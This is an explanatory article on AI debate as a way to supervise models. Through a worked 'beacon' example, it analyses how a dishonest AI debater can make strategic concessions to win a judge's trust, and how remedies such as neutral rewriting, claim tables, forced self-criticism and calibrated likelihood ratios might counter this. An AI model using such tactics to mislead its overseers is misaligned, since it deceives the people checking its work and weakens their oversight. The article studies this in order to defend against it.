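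If judges decide only on positive proof, honest debaters lose the cases they can support but not prove. This standard also gives up part of the original argument for debate, because Irving and colleagues hoped that a judge could accept a claim when the opponent had failed to refute it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* describes the standard as a worst-case fallback and suggests that judges could rely more on unrefuted claims as debaters improve.

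In Bowman's setup, the debaters' rewards depend on the judge's confidence, so leaving the judge at 50–50 also helps a dishonest debater that would otherwise lose. It might concede points just to make the question look balanced.

### Rewriting speeches in a neutral style

Another option is to have a separate AI system rewrite each speech in plain language before the judge reads it. The dishonest debater might write:

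> To be fair to the other side, Marta did have a key to the beacon room, and I can see why suspicion falls on her. I mention it because the judge should have the whole picture.

The neutral version would be:

> Marta had a key to the beacon room.

The rewrite removes the courtesy, the acknowledgement and the explanation for confessing, so it would also remove the extra trust that Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues found when speakers explained why they were confessing. It keeps the concession itself because that is a fact about the case, and deleting it would hide evidence from the judge.

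Telling the judge to ignore style has the same limitation. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) instructs its judge to consider only the substance of the arguments, not their presentation. A judge could follow that instruction perfectly and still be impressed that the storm's defender admitted Marta had a key.

No published debate experiment appears to have tested neutral rewriting, but AI judges are sensitive to style. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared pairs of answers that differed in formatting. People preferred the formatted answer 57 percent of the time, while four of the five AI judges preferred it 73 to 97 percent of the time. The paper recommends making the formatting uniform before judging or telling judges to ignore it.

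*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) shows how such rewriting might work. In it, a language model changed the surface quality of answers while preserving their content as far as possible. But the purpose was to create biased test cases, so the paper doesn't show whether removing style improves verdicts.

Rewriting arguments in a neutral style would leave a dishonest debater's choice of facts unchanged, and facts can persuade without any style. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) cites earlier findings that conversations full of facts are particularly effective at changing people's views on policy.

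To remove the credit for conceding, the rewriter would also have to hide who made each point. It could put the facts both sides accept into one unsigned list. The judge would learn that Marta had a key and could weigh that fact, but would not know which debater to credit for admitting it.

Honest debaters would lose the credit as well, which matters if they do concede more often. Rewriting can also lose meaning. If a debater says the mast lights "probably" shared a circuit with the beacon, a rewriter that treats "probably" as a stylistic hedge will present a guess as a fact.

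### Lists of claims and evidence

A stricter format could require debaters to fill in a table instead of writing a speech. For the dishonest debater in the beacon story, it might look like this:

| Claim | Quote | How the quote supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The storm put the beacon out | "the wind took the mast lights one by one" | The beacon stood on the same mast |

The last column makes the weak step easier to see, since being on the same mast doesn't mean the beacon went out with the other lights. The debater also has nowhere to put the key, because it doesn't support their claim. But the honest debater has nowhere to concede that the storm damaged the roof. If the designers add a column for points the debater accepts, debaters can again make strategic concessions as well as honest ones.

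Participants in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* thought that asking AI debaters for bulleted lists might get more information out of them. They also advised judges to watch for quotes that had little to do with the surrounding argument, which would be easier to spot in a table. Even so, the paper recommends free text for future debates, with quotes mixed into the arguments and a judge who can ask questions.

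A table also needs a way to check the quotes. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified evidence, a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer is correct.

Designers can also restrict the judge's answer, for example by requiring the judge to name the passage that supports the verdict. A judge who chose the storm would have to cite the line about the mast lights and might notice how little it proves.

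Such rules can backfire. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) examined software that checks whether an AI judge's verdict can be traced to a passage and replaces the verdict with "not enough information" if the check fails. Across ten judges, these rules removed a correct verdict more than twice as often as they produced one. In 27 cases, the judge's verdict contradicted its own reading of the passages, and the software threw out the whole answer, even though the reading pointed to the correct verdict in 19 of those cases.

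*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a more radical change, in which two AI models that disagree about an expert-level question look for the crux, the premise, step or subquestion that divides them. After each exchange, each model can keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or run out of turns, and a judge then gives the final answer. Judges were right 62.1 percent of the time with this format and 49.2 percent with ordinary debate.

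Conceding that Marta had a key would gain a debater little in this format, because the two sides don't disagree about the key. But Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and they say a fundamentally dishonest model would be a similar problem for both formats. For example, a model determined to defend the storm explanation could insist that the crux was whether anyone would black out a beacon over spare parts.

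### Making both debaters criticize themselves

Designers could also require each debater to begin with the strongest points against its own answer. Since both have to do this, the fact that a debater has conceded something has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the judge learns nothing from it.

The points the debaters choose can still be informative. The honest debater would mention the storm damage, which favors the storm by 1.5 to 1. If the dishonest debater followed the rule, it would have to mention the switch, which favors Marta's guilt by 20 to 1. Together, these two points make Marta's guilt about 13 times as likely as the storm.

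A dishonest debater would rather concede the key than the switch. Leaving out the switch breaks no rule when concessions are voluntary, but if debaters must concede the strongest point against them, the honest debater can quote the passage about the switch to show that its opponent broke the rule. The judge should still allow for honest mistakes, since a debater may misjudge which point is strongest or overlook one in a long text.

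No published debate experiment appears to have tested this rule. The consultancies in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* came close, because judges could ask a consultant for evidence against its own answer. Dishonest human consultants could deny that any existed, but when a judge asked GPT-4 about the other answer, its replies often revealed that it was defending the wrong one.

Judges reached the right verdict in 87 percent of consultancies with a dishonest AI consultant and 74 percent with an honest one. The researchers suggest that judges could detect a dishonest consultant from a bad lie or a good argument for the other side, but could never fully rule out that an honest one was lying. They also expect judges to have more trouble getting evidence from powerful experts that are better at hiding it.

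Requiring debaters to criticize their own case could be unfair to an honest debater with a very strong one. That debater may have only weak objections to offer, so a judge could suspect it of hiding something. The rule should therefore let a debater say that it has found no serious objection, and penalize the debater only if the opponent produces one.

### Learning from past debates

Judges don't have to guess how much a concession means if they have records of debates with known answers. Suppose that in 200 such debates, the honest debater conceded a point in 80 and the dishonest debater in 100. The likelihood ratio is:

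(80 ÷ 200) ÷ (100 ÷ 200) = 0.8

If the judge starts at even odds, a concession lowers the probability that the debater making it is the honest one to 44 percent. If the two debaters decide independently and only one concedes, that debater has a 40 percent chance of being the honest one. With only 200 debates, the true ratio of the honest debater's concession rate to the dishonest debater's could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.64 to 1.

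The ratio of 0.8 doesn't necessarily mean that dishonest debaters use concessions as a tactic, because they usually have more to concede. Suppose there was a suitable point to concede in all 200 of the dishonest debaters' cases but only 160 of the honest debaters' cases. Both groups then conceded in half the cases where they could, so a judge can't tell whether a debater is honest from their choice to concede.

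Combining all kinds of concessions can be even more misleading. The same totals might break down like this:

| Kind of concession | Honest debaters | Dishonest debaters | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 50 | 90 | 0.56 |
| Costly | 30 | 10 | 3.0 |
| Any | 80 | 100 | 0.8 |

In this example, a concession that weakens the debater's case is good evidence of honesty, but a judge who uses the overall ratio would hold it against them. Researchers who know all the facts can sort past concessions into these groups, but a judge who doesn't will find it harder to tell which group a new one belongs to.

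Starting from a fixed number at least makes judges more consistent. Epstein had AI models referee the same wargame moves twice. When the models set the difficulty of each move themselves, 14 to 16 percent of the outcomes changed on the second run, compared with only 3 to 6 percent when they started from a number in the rulebook and adjusted it. Epstein points out that consistent rulings can still be wrong, and a debate judge using an outdated ratio would keep making the same error.

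Training makes the ratio go out of date. Suppose developers train the debaters against a judge who uses 0.8. Conceding now hurts a debater's chances, so both sides do it less. The dishonest debaters might cut back further if they had conceded mainly to gain trust, while the honest ones sometimes have to grant a point to explain the evidence. The developers then recalculate the ratio, and training continues with the updated judge. Here is how the numbers might change:

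| Stage | Honest debaters who concede | Dishonest debaters who concede | Actual ratio | Ratio the judge uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| After training against this judge | 40 of 200 | 20 of 200 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| After training against the updated judge | 120 of 200 | 160 of 200 | 0.75 | 2.0 |

In the second row, a debater who concedes is the honest one 67 percent of the time, but the judge's estimate is 44 percent. In the third, the true rate is 43 percent and the judge's estimate is 67. Each update is accurate when the developers make it, but the debaters then adapt to it. More frequent updates would shorten the periods when the judge is wrong. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* recommends that people keep supervising an AI judge as the debaters improve.

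All of this requires feedback. Jones and colleagues found that people needed it to learn which advisers to trust, but debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows. Developers would have to calibrate the judge on easier questions and hope that the same ratio holds for harder ones. Bowman calls this kind of transfer a big open question. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* adds that AI judges may be much worse at telling persuasive arguments from sound ones on subjective questions than in mathematics.

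### When judges discount too much

If judges punish every concession, honest debaters will stop conceding points. The honest debater in the beacon story would no longer admit that the storm damaged the roof, because it would lose credit once for the damage and again for admitting it.

In a debate, the judge may hear about the roof damage anyway, because the dishonest debater has a strong incentive to mention it, but in a consultancy nobody else will bring it up. Even in a debate, the judge no longer knows that both sides accept the point, and may waste a round on whether the damage happened at all.

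Punishing concessions also weakens the honest debater's replies. The debater's best answer to the quote about the mast lights is that the wind did put them out, but the beacon was on a different circuit. This answer concedes that the quote is accurate. If the penalty for conceding is too large, the honest debater will do better to ignore the quote, even though it is the dishonest debater's main evidence.

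People can be too suspicious of debaters even without a warning about concessions. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), a quarter of the participants mistrusted the arguments they read. The researchers wondered whether it was wrong to give people misleading arguments from the start, but noted that misleading answers may do more harm when people don't expect them.

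Researchers must measure trust in honest and dishonest speakers separately to detect this kind of damage. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) scores a method as the logarithm of the judge's belief in a truthful agent minus the logarithm of the judge's belief in a lying one. If those beliefs are 0.8 and 0.6, the score is about 0.29.

That score can hide over-discounting in a consultancy. Suppose a warning lowers the judge's belief in truthful consultants from 0.8 to 0.6 and in lying ones from 0.6 to 0.45. The score stays at 0.29, even though belief in truthful consultants has fallen by 20 percentage points. Researchers should report both beliefs along with the score.

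Anyone testing a remedy should also try it on more than one judge. In one setting in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, though that drop could be due to chance. A warning about concessions might likewise help one judge and make another too suspicious.
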